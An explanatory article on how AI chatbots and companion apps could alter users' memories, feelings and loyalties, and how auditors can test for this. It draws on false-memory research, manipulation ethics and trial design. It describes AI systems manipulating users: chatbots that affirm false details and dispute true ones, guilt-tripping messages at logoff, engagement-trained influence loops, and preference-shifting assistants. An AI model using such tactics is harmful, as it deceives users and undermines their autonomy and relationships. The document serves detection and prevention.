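# Detecting and limiting AI influence on human memory, feelings and loyalty

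## Memory, conditioning and attachment, and what an AI system can do with them

Covert influence changes a person's memory, feelings, choices or loyalties by means, or for aims, that are hidden from that person. Interrogators, advertisers and confidence tricksters practised it long before there were computers, but the concern about AI systems is newer. Many people now talk every day with chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary language, and some use companion apps, chatbots that companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant. These conversations can run for months, usually in private, and often turn to the user's past, family and worries. If they altered what the user remembers or whom the user trusts, the user would find it hard to notice.

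Influence is unavoidable in conversation and often welcome. A chatbot that shows a smoker the mortality figures gives a reason to quit, and the smoker can check the figures and weigh them. Manipulation, by contrast, bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Psychologists have studied several ways this can happen, and the oldest relevant experiments concern memory.

### Recall as reconstruction

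Many memory researchers think of memory as a reconstruction rather than a recording. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, describe remembering as a flexible recombination of stored traces, inferences and expectations. This flexibility helps people plan for situations they have never met, but it also means that a memory can include details that were never part of the event.

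In the classic demonstration, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked after each how fast the cars had been going. Students whose question used the verb "smashed" gave a mean estimate of 40.8 miles per hour, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The true speed mattered much less. The mean estimate was 37.7 for a staged crash at 20 miles per hour, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two at 40.

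Loftus and Palmer saw that this result could have a simpler explanation. A student who is unsure whether the speed was 30 or 40 may choose based on the verb, with no change in the memory itself. They therefore ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched the same film. Fifty were asked about speed with the verb "smashed", fifty with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them answered several questions, including whether they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group not asked about speed. The last group provides the baseline, which is what comparable people report without the influence being studied. The difference between the two verbs remained among students who had given similar speed estimates, so the students who reported glass were not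 just inferring it from a high estimate. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what a person perceives and what they hear afterwards merge over time, until the person can no longer tell which source a detail came from.

The speed effect is famous, but it "has proven difficult to replicate", according to *Assessing the role of elaboration and pragmatics in a classic framing effect*, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the original study. The paper describes two further experiments, with 1,204 people, that tested whether the effect depends on participants first writing a description of the accident, as the original students did, and on how much more violent they think one verb is than the other.

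There is far more evidence for the broader phenomenon, the misinformation effect, in which misleading information that a person meets after an event enters their memory of it. In the standard design, everyone sees the same event, half then receive a misleading detail, and all try to recall what they saw. Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, cite scores of such studies. In one, people watched a video of a killing in a town square and then read an account that described a blue vehicle as white. When asked later, they tended to remember it as white. In some experiments the misled group did worse by 30 or 40 per cent. Loftus and Pickrell write that new information enters memory "precisely because we do not detect its influence".

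A false memory, in the broad sense, is a recollection of something that did not happen or that differs materially from what happened. Loftus and Pickrell tested whether people could falsely remember a whole event, not just a detail such as the colour of a car. They asked a relative of each of 24 people for three true stories from that person's childhood, and added an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five, crying, and being rescued by an elderly woman. The participants wrote down what they remembered of all four events, then discussed them in two friendly but insistent interviews. By the end, 6 of the 24 (25 per cent) claimed to remember the invented event in full or in part. Loftus and Pickrell called this an existence proof and made no claim about how many people in general could be misled.

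Almost thirty years later, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the study with 123 people and a preregistered analysis plan. The proportion with a false memory rose from 15 per cent in the first written answers to 19 per cent in the first interview and 35 per cent in the second. Scoboria and colleagues had meanwhile scored 423 transcripts from eight earlier implantation studies on one scale, because the original teams had used different definitions and reported rates from 0 to 65 per cent. They classed 30.4 per cent as false memories and found some acceptance of the event in another 23 per cent. The false memory rate was 46.1 per cent when the suggestion contained facts about the person's own life and the researchers asked the person to imagine the scene but did not show a photograph of it.

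These percentages depend heavily on who decides what counts as remembering. The 35 per cent comes from researchers' reading of the transcripts. When Murphy and colleagues asked the participants, only 14 per cent said they remembered being lost, and a further 52 per cent said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin checked the same transcripts for six core details of the invented story. The people the first team had judged to have a false memory explicitly recalled fewer than two of the six on average, and some never mentioned being lost. Many also described similar events that may really have happened to them. When Andrews and Brewin excluded these cases and took self-reports into account, the rate fell to 4 per cent.

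Wade and colleagues replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that the stricter criteria wrongly exclude false memories, since people build such memories partly from real experience. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) largely sides with the critics but faults both counts. Agreement between coders fell as low as 0.60 in the replication and 0.49 in the reanalysis, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want about 0.8. The paper adds that implanting a memory takes considerable effort, because researchers have to supply a coherent story, attribute it to a trusted relative, place it among true stories and repeatedly ask people to recall it.

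The rate of complete, vivid false memories is unsettled and may be low. False beliefs about the past are clearly more common, and they matter nearly as much here. Someone who wrongly believes that her brother once abandoned her in a shop may treat him differently, even if she can't picture it happening.

### Three kinds of conditioning

A person can also remember the facts correctly but come to feel differently about them. The emotional meaning of a memory is the feeling and personal significance that a person attaches to the remembered event, person or thing. One way it changes is through conditioning, which is learning from what regularly goes together or from what follows an action.

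In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, a neutral signal repeatedly comes before something that triggers an automatic response, until the signal triggers a response by itself. A patient with a history of painful dental work hears the drill in the next room, expects pain and tenses. In evaluative conditioning, a person comes to like something more or less because it has repeatedly appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. A song that might otherwise have been forgettable becomes a favourite because it was always playing during a happy summer, but hearing it doesn't make the listener expect anything to happen. If a friend's name keeps coming up alongside complaints and bad news, evaluative conditioning could reduce a person's warmth towards the friend, even though every fact they remember about the friend is still accurate.

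In operant conditioning, people repeat an action more often when a reward follows it and less often when none does. A parent who buys sweets at the checkout to stop a child whining unintentionally teaches the child to whine more at the next checkout.

How long such a habit lasts depends on the reward schedule, the rule that decides when and for which actions a person is rewarded. B. F. Skinner and his colleagues found in animals that behaviour continues for longer after rewards stop if the rewards were unpredictable than if they came every time. Part of the reason is that it is harder to tell when unpredictable rewards have stopped. If someone's phone has shown a new message at every check, the first empty check is a clear sign that something has changed. But if each check has a one in ten chance of turning up a message, ten checks in a row will all be empty about 35 per cent of the time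 (0.9 to the power of 10), so the person can infer very little from them and has no obvious point at which to stop. Slot machines use this type of schedule. An algorithm can also adjust the schedule to each person's earlier choices.

### Liking, habit, bond and attachment

People say they are "attached" to almost anything they strongly prefer, including a brand of coffee. Psychologists distinguish several things this word can mean, and a person may have any of them without the others.

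Liking is a favourable evaluation that is easy to change. A person who likes one café will happily try another. A habit is an action that a familiar setting triggers more or less automatically, through repetition. It can continue after the liking has gone, as when people keep opening an app at breakfast after they have stopped enjoying it. An affectionate bond is a lasting tie to a particular individual whom nobody else can replace. A person with such a bond wants to be close to that individual and is distressed by unwanted separation.

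Psychologists define attachment more narrowly still. In the theory that John Bowlby founded and Mary Ainsworth developed, it is a bond in which a person seeks safety and comfort from the other. A frightened child runs to its mother (a "safe haven") and, once calm, goes off to explore because it can return to her (a "secure base"). A mother's love for her infant, though strong, is ordinarily not an attachment in this sense, because she does not look to the infant for protection. Adults form attachments too, most often to partners. Researchers disagree about whether people's ties to chatbots ever meet this definition.

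A bond or a habit may lead to loyalty or dependence. Loyalty is a lasting preference for a system, its maker or someone the system favours, even when this goes against the person's own interests. A person is dependent on a system when they find it hard to rely on it less and that reliance displaces other relationships or their own judgement. Either can occur without the other. For example, a user who relies on a chatbot for every decision but switches to a rival as soon as it is cheaper is dependent on chatbots but not loyal to any one of them.

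### What an AI system adds

An AI system can combine more of these psychological effects in one place, and sustain them for longer, than earlier methods could. The effects themselves don't depend on computers. Leading questions work on paper, and slot machines can be entirely mechanical.

A conversation with a chatbot is private and different for each user, whereas a poster or a television advertisement is the same for everyone and open to public criticism. The conversation may also return to the same memory or the same relative dozens of times, and Szojka and colleagues identify repeated recall of a suggested event as one of the ingredients in the implantation studies. Many systems also store facts about the user between conversations. Loftus and Pickrell had to ask a relative where the family used to shop and who usually came along before they could write a plausible story about the mall.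 A user may type such details into a chatbot unprompted. The chatbot also replies within seconds and takes account of what the user has just written. This can matter for memory even in a single sitting. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot which affirmed people's wrong answers about a filmed robbery left more false memories than a questionnaire with the same misleading questions.

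Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, offers a model of how sensing and reply could combine. His subject is AI eyewear, glasses that film the wearer's surroundings and add computer-made images and voices to them, and he borrows the model from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with self-correcting machines. A thermostat has a target temperature, a thermometer and a heater. When the room is too cold the heater goes on, and when it is warm enough the heater goes off. In Rosenberg's version the person takes the place of the room. The target is an "influence objective", such as getting the wearer to buy a certain car. Cameras, microphones and eye-trackers do the work of the thermometer, and a generative AI system, one that produces speech and images on demand, does the work of thermostat and heater. The system then

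1. directs some influence at the person,
2. detects the person's reaction,
3. adjusts its tactics to that reaction, and
4. repeats these steps until it comes as near as it can to the objective.

Rosenberg imagines a wearer in a coffeehouse who overhears a computer-generated couple praising their new car. If the wearer's attention picks up at the mention of the engine, the couple talks about performance. If it drifts when they get to the sound system, they drop the subject. The wearer therefore influences the conversation without speaking. Rosenberg adds that over many such encounters, the platform can record which approaches work on this person, who meets a new face each time and so learns nothing about the platform.

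The chapter argues from theory that such a loop is possible, but it contains no experiment, so it can't show how strong the loop would be. A thermometer measures temperature well and a heater reliably warms a room, but a widened pupil may mean interest, alarm or dimmer light, and nobody has a reliable way to change a person's opinion of a car. How much such a system could achieve depends on how well it reads people and how much they respond, and both have to be measured. An ordinary text chatbot has much less to go on than the glasses. It has the user's words, perhaps the time between messages, and whether the user comes back, though people do tell chatbots a great deal.

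Training creates a slower feedback loop. Developers commonly have people compare two replies to the same message, train a second program to predict which reply people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. A company can also train the chatbot to increase session length or the chance that a user returns the next day. Approval and time spent are easy to record, but neither is the same as benefit to the user. If users generally give better ratings to replies that agree with them, training on those ratings will favour replies that confirm a user's mistaken memory of a quarrel. If people keep talking for another ten minutes when the chatbot expresses hurt at the end of a chat, training on session length will favour such expressions too.

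An AI system can manipulate its users without anyone intending it. Rosenberg's loop starts from a sponsor with something to sell, but the four steps are the same when the target is minutes of use, and an engineer who sets that target may never have thought about guilt or loneliness. The system doesn't need to intend to deceive either. It is enough that some replies became more frequent because they scored better, much as the child's whining did. Implantation research grew out of a similar case. As Murphy and colleagues recount, the worry at the time was that therapists who used suggestive techniques were unwittingly planting memories of abuse in their clients, and a therapist's good faith would not have made such a memory true. An auditor who finds no plan to manipulate anyone in a company's documents has learned something about the company's intentions but still has to find out what happened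 to its users.

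## Stating the suspected change and the comparison that would show it

The complaint "it is manipulating people" is too vague to test until an auditor says what changed, in whom, over what period, by what hidden means, and compared with what.

Suppose Ines's friend Tom cancelled a weekend away the night before, and she lost a £150 deposit. They argued in a café, and before he left he apologised and offered to pay half. Over the next month Ines talked about the argument most evenings with a companion app, and now she doesn't want to see Tom. Her sister blames the app.

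The sister may be right, but friends often grow less close after a quarrel even when no app is involved. A testable claim would be that adults who discuss a recent quarrel with this app for four weeks feel less close to the friend than similar adults who use a version that never brings the friend up unprompted. The difference should appear at the end of the four weeks and still be present three months later. If both groups feel equally close to their friends, the unprompted mentions are probably not weakening the friendships.

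The comparison determines what the test can show. Comparing the app with a version without the unprompted mentions isolates the effect of that one tactic, which helps a developer decide what to change. Comparing users with people who have no chatbot measures the app's whole effect, including that of going over a quarrel every evening, which people might also get from keeping a diary.

### Remembered facts and emotional meaning

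Whoever makes the claim also has to specify whether the app changed the facts Ines remembers or their emotional meaning. Her feelings may have formed openly, through things she noticed and could weigh, or the app may have engineered them by means she didn't see. Together, these two distinctions give four possibilities for her case.

| | Feeling formed openly | Feeling engineered |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts intact** | Ines remembers the apology. The chatbot asks whether Tom has let her down before. She recalls two other cancellations and decides to see less of him. | Ines remembers the apology. The chatbot has mostly brought Tom up when she was already upset, and was warmest when she criticised him. She now goes cold at his name and can't say why. |
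| **Facts altered** | The chatbot's summary of the quarrel omits the apology, and Ines comes to remember that Tom left without one. She is angry, for a reason she can state. | Ines no longer remembers the apology, and the chatbot has also kept bringing Tom up on her worst evenings. She has a false reason to be angry and a coldness that doesn't depend on it. |

In the top left cell, the friendship suffers, but nobody has manipulated Ines. The top right case is the easiest to miss, because she would pass any memory test and every sentence the chatbot wrote about Tom may be true. The likely mechanisms there are evaluative and operant conditioning.

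In the bottom-left case, a careless summary is enough to do the harm. Ines's anger follows sensibly from something false, so it should ease if she finds the text message in which Tom repeated his apology. In the bottom-right case, the same message may correct her memory but leave her just as cold, since feelings can outlast the beliefs that caused them. Correcting the facts is therefore a remedy and also a rough test of which case applies.

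The auditor needs different evidence for the rows and the columns. Messages, receipts and Tom's own account help establish whether her facts are right. To find out how the feeling formed, the auditor needs transcripts of the chats and, ideally, some knowledge of what the company trained the app to do.

### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle reviews their accounts in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). Most treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

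In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an influential account of the first type. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They call an influence covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. They accept that manipulation can cost people money but think the deeper harm is to their autonomy.

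This describes the top right cell well, but it fits guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure poorly. The target can usually see exactly what is going on, yet most people still call these tactics manipulation. For example, when Ines says goodnight and the app replies "leaving me already?", she can see the plea. One answer is that the aim can be hidden even when the tactic is visible. Ines may well not know that the company trained the app to lengthen sessions. However, as Noggle points out, a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the aim nor the tactic.

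An auditor can avoid this dispute by asking separately whether the influence was covert and whether it bypassed the person's reasoning. The goodnight message could be manipulative even if the company announced its purpose on the login page.

Noggle's own account from 1996 belongs to the trickery group. He proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that manipulation is the attempt to make them fall short of those norms. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. The account covers emotional meaning directly. Ines may believe nothing false about Tom, but if the app has made her as angry about a cancelled weekend as she would be about a betrayal, her anger does not suit the situation.

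But it is hard to say how much anger a cancelled weekend deserves. Some philosophers go by what the manipulator thinks appropriate, and others by an objective standard. A chatbot may have no view of what is appropriate, and people will dispute an auditor's view. The account also does not easily explain nagging, which can work without any false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened it to say that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement, as when a worn-out parent buys the phone. It is still disputed whether all manipulative pressure works that way.

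Other philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Anne Barnhill, whom Noggle cites, suggests that for many practical purposes it matters more to identify the specific feature that prompted the charge and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. This is good advice for an auditor. A developer can check whether the app mentions Tom when Ines tries to log off, and people can then argue about whether it should.

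### Therapy and good advice

Therapists change people's feelings on purpose. One might help Ines with reappraisal, which means thinking about an event differently to change how it feels, perhaps by considering what else was happening in Tom's life that week. Any test for manipulation must not flag this kind of help. Consent, transparency, reasons and later endorsement are plausible tests, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

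Most therapy is acceptable because the client consents to it. Ines knows that her therapist is trying to change how she feels, and she can stop going. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can't consent to covert influence. But people often agree to a service without knowing its methods. Clients had agreed to see the therapists who were said to be unwittingly planting memories of abuse, and a user who accepts an app's terms has agreed to even fewer specifics. Consent also isn't always necessary, since a friend can tell Ines that she is being unfair without asking permission first.

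Transparency makes an influence easier to resist, but guilt trips show that it isn't enough. It is also unclear how much a speaker has to disclose. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die, and a surgeon has to present the odds one way or the other. Noggle argues that deliberately choosing a framing can still be manipulative, though some people infer that it can't be because some framing is unavoidable. Noggle's example is a passenger on a packed subway train who takes advantage of the unavoidable bumping to knock a rival for a job out of the closing doors. Likewise, a chatbot has to mention some details of a quarrel before others, but this doesn't excuse every choice of details.

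Asking users whether they noticed an influence does not reliably measure transparency. They may misunderstand how the system works, and Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether the system changed them can prompt them to say yes.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Emotional framing is a typical worry because, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), it can sway a judgement through feeling rather than the merits of an argument.

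An appeal to emotion can be fair, however. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may tell a smoker nothing new, but they are not obviously manipulative. Asking Ines how she would feel if a friend dropped her over one cancelled weekend is not manipulative either. True statements can also mislead. A chatbot could list every time Tom was late and leave out the day he helped her move house. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that fair persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. An auditor should therefore judge each tactic separately instead of giving the whole conversation one label.

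An AI's influence may change how a person later judges that influence. This can make their later endorsement an unreliable test, even though it seems the most respectful one because it lets them decide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

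In their second example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total goes from −100 to 0 to +100, so by the third exposure converting him counts as a net gain. The same numbers could describe a frightened patient who refuses a treatment and is later glad that someone talked her into it. Most people would judge the two cases differently, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which changes are legitimate.

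Giving the final say to the earlier self doesn't solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns its user Charlie's values when he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and it then keeps encouraging those patterns. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious one allows an influence only if every version of the person, before and after, would rate the result at least as highly as having the system do nothing. In many cases, including Bob's, doing nothing is the only option that meets this test.

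An auditor can still use part of this idea by asking people beforehand which changes they would welcome and which they would oppose. If Ines said in the first week that she hoped to make up with Tom, her later contentment without him is weaker evidence that the app served her well.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Some disagreements about manipulation are about where the harm lies. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which results from what a person comes to believe or do, from process harm, which manipulation does to the person's autonomy or ability to think, whatever happens next. Either can occur alone. In one of their examples, an AI system uses sound reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person later develops an eating disorder, which is a serious outcome harm that involved no manipulation.

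Manipulation can also benefit its target. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. Many people would think the friend was justified but still wish he had found another way. If that is right, a company can't answer a charge of manipulation just by showing that its users are better off.

Process harm and outcome harm require different evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's propensity, or how often it produces manipulative cues, as a proxy for process harm. For outcome harm it uses efficacy, or how far people's beliefs or actions change compared with a baseline. But a change isn't necessarily harmful. If Tom has been a bad friend for years, Ines may be better off without him, and a trial that measures only closeness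 wouldn't show whether she is.

### Choosing the baseline

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues write that anyone who claims an AI system influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?" Their own answer is to compare how the person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. Formally, write θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the person's state of mind at successive moments. The system has influenced the person if

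P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | system) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | system does nothing).

The comparison is between how a person changes over time with the AI's influence and how they would have changed without it. The person's starting point is a poor baseline because people change anyway. Someone who reads the news every day will hold different opinions in a year, and it would be odd to count all of that change as manipulation.

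In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried to estimate how users' tastes would change without a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts or videos to show someone. They approximated having no recommender with one that picked items at random, and ran it on simulated users whose tastes shifted over time. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement drove these users towards one narrow set of tastes, whereas with random items they drifted the other way. Comparing the users' final tastes only with their starting tastes would therefore have missed part of the recommender's effect.

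The team then rated the items that users had picked under the engagement-maximising recommender. The picks scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes that recommender had given the users, but −1.09 when judged by the tastes the same users would have had with random items. The team also trained a recommender with a penalty for departing from users' initial and natural tastes. Its two scores were 5.28 and 4.57, so it lost some engagement but served users fairly well by either set of tastes. The users were simulated, and the team deliberately chose a setting in which shifting their tastes would raise engagement.

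A random feed is easy to build, but it is less clear what "doing nothing" means for a companion app. Without the app, Ines might have talked to her sister, kept a diary or opened a different chatbot, and each would give a different baseline. An auditor has to choose one and explain why. If the worry is that the app displaces people's friends, comparing it with talking to nobody would make the app look better than it should.

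### Designing the trial

Researchers usually run a randomised trial to estimate what would have happened anyway. They assign people by chance either to a group that gets the app as it is or to a control group that gets the alternative named in the claim. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Comparing the app's users with people who don't use it isn't enough, because someone who takes a quarrel to an app every evening may have been lonelier or angrier from the start.

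The researchers should measure closeness to the friend before anyone starts and again at the end. Suppose that people join shortly after a quarrel and rate their closeness at 4 out of 10 on average. Four weeks later, the average is 4.6 in the group with the ordinary app and 5.5 in the group whose app doesn't mention the friend unprompted. Closeness rose by 1.5 points without the mentions and by only 0.6 with them, so the mentions reduced the recovery by 0.9 points. Without the second group for comparison, the first would seem to have benefited. Both groups should have the same number of interviews, because repeated recall can change a memory.

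A follow-up after, say, three months shows whether the change lasts. Researchers should try to reach everyone, including people who stopped using the app, and count them in the group they started in. Otherwise the results will mostly reflect the users who liked the app enough to stay.

It would be wrong to turn people against their real friends to see whether it can be done. Akbulut and colleagues rule out causing real harm in their experiments for the same reason, and use low-stakes tasks. These tasks are less realistic, and King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them. If a product is already in use, researchers can often avoid this problem by removing the suspected tactic for a random half of consenting users.

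The trial also has to be large enough. Suppose that 20 per cent of people in the control group have stopped speaking to the friend after three months, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 25 per cent. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference of the size they care about. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

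n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference the auditor hopes to detect, so small effects require much larger groups. About 290 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent. If a fifth of participants are likely to drop out before the follow-up, an auditor looking for the five-point rise would need to recruit about 1,360 per group.

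A trial with only 200 people per group would detect that five-point rise about 22 per cent of the time. If a company ran such a trial and exactly 20 per cent of each group had stopped speaking to their friend, the result would still be compatible with the app raising the figure by nearly eight percentage points.

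## Testing whether a system has changed what people remember

Nobody filmed Ines and Tom's argument in the café, so an auditor cannot measure how far her memory of it has moved from what happened. A controlled test has to start with a fully recorded event. Psychologists designed such tests to study the misinformation effect, and researchers have recently adapted them to chatbots. Police forces have a practical interest in the results. *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* lists first interviews with witnesses among the tasks chatbots could in theory take on, and notes that the British government launched a national AI centre for policing in June 2026.

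### The procedure

A basic test has five steps.

1. Show participants an event, usually a short film, and list in advance what did and did not happen in it.
2. Give them an unrelated task for a few minutes so that the event is less fresh, and assign them at random to the system or to a control group.
3. Have the system question its group about the event. Most of the questions are ordinary, but a few critical ones contain a false detail.
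4. After another unrelated task, ask both groups whether they saw each false detail and a number of true ones, and how sure they are.
5. Ask the same questions again after a delay, such as a week.

Suppose a film shows two men leaving a shop, and neither has an umbrella. A critical question might be "Did the man with the umbrella leave first?" It seems to be about who left first, but anyone who answers it has to assume that one of the men had an umbrella. In step 4, the researchers ask whether there was an umbrella.

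Some people will report a false detail without any prompting, perhaps because rain in the film suggested it, and the control group shows how many. Questions about true details help to separate a change in memory from a greater readiness to say yes. A system that only made people readier to say yes would increase reports of both false and true details, whereas one that replaced real details with invented ones would increase false reports and reduce correct ones. Confidence matters because someone who is sure of a false detail has little reason to check it.

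These steps don't show which mistakes people had made before they used the system. Battista, Lanciano and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, an experiment without AI, by testing recall twice. Their 184 participants watched a film in which a professor and a student touched, and described it immediately. A day later, they received either neutral or misleading information about the professor and then described the film again. Because the control group also received information, comparing the groups isolates the effect of misleading information.

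However, an early recall can change the result. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, found that people who gave a quick first account to a chatbot remembered the event better in a later interview. A chatbot's questions can therefore help memory as well as harm it. Researchers can allow for the effect of early recall by asking only a random half of the participants for one.

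### The first test of a chatbot

Chan and colleagues appear to have run the first test of this kind on a chatbot that uses a large language model, the type of program behind most current chatbots. Their 200 participants watched two and a half minutes of silent security camera footage of an armed robbery in a shop. They could not pause it, and a cover story hid the study's purpose.

A control group of fifty people took the memory test without being questioned first. The other 150 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One, for example, mentioned the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Fifty of them answered on an online form, and another fifty typed their answers to a scripted "AI police chatbot" that moved on to the next question without comment. The last fifty answered a generative chatbot, which ran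 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and commented on each answer.

The researchers had instructed the generative chatbot to treat answers that accepted a false detail as consistent with the evidence. The chatbot often added supporting details of its own, and it also disputed correct answers. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but when one participant doubted that any of them did, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

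In the memory test, people answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Chan and colleagues counted any answer above 4 about a false detail as a false memory, so a hesitant 5 counted as much as a certain 7. The table gives the average share of the five false details that each group accepted, for all 200 people on the first day and for the 194 who returned a week later. The excess is the difference from the control group, in percentage points.

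| Group | First day | One week later | Excess, first day | Excess, one week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 | 16.4 |

The 36.4 per cent is a share of answers, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users. People in that group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details.

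On the first day, the difference between the scripted chatbot and the survey could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that the chat format mattered by itself. The generative chatbot did clearly worse than both. It asked the same questions as the scripted one, which suggests that its comments on people's answers accounted for the extra 9.6 points.

As Chan and colleagues emphasise, false memories remained constant over the week among people who used the generative chatbot. But they nearly doubled in the control group, so the gap between the two groups shrank by more than a third. By then, this gap was the only statistically clear difference between any two groups. False memories were still more common with the generative chatbot than with the plain survey, but the difference had shrunk to 7.6 points and could be due to chance.

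Chan and colleagues suggest that the control group got worse because people increasingly confused what they had seen with what they had imagined or heard about later. The first day's test may also have contributed. Everyone answered questions about all five false details, including whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car and whether one had a tattoo, so the control group had met these details before the second test. Researchers could check this by testing some control participants only after a week.

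The results for confidence are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues subtracted 4 from each false-memory answer to get a score of up to 3, and the average was 1.02 with the generative chatbot and 0.48 in the control group. After a week the averages were 1.12 and 0.68. The lowest answer that counts as a false memory is 5, which gives a score of 1, so averages below 1 must include zeros where there was no false memory. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect how many false details people accepted rather than how sure they were of them. Confidence in true memories was almost the same in both groups, at 2.26 and 2.28 on the first day.

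### False details in summaries, conversations and pictures

The control group in the robbery study answered no questions before the memory test. Ten or twenty minutes of questioning might have muddled people's memories a little even if every question had been accurate. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Slip Through the Chat* by including honest versions of the AI system.

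Researchers gave each of 180 people one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, and divided them into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further before the memory test. Two groups read an AI-written summary of the article, and two discussed it with a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each format, one group received accurate information and the other received a mixture of true and false points. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether a particular point had appeared in the article, ten about real points and five about false ones.

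Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who had talked with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups. Chan and colleagues found no such loss of confidence, so the effect may depend on the material or on how the false points relate to the true ones.

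The misleading summary had a weaker effect. According to the paper's abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. The study had 36 people in each group, and only 12 for each article, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an anonymous blog post, reports second-hand that people who used the misleading chatbot had 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group. In one exchange it describes, the chatbot mentioned rumours that security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked how the user would balance security and privacy. Like the question about the man with the umbrella, this draws attention away from the false detail. Anyone reading transcripts should therefore also check the chatbot's questions for claims they present as true.

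False details can also come from pictures, which phones now routinely edit. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 200 people look through 24 photographs for two minutes, play a computer game for two minutes, and then look at a second set of images or videos. One group of 50 saw the same photographs again. A second group saw a set in which the researchers had edited 12 of the photographs with AI, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. A third group saw five-second AI-generated videos made from the original photographs, and the fourth saw videos made from the edited set.

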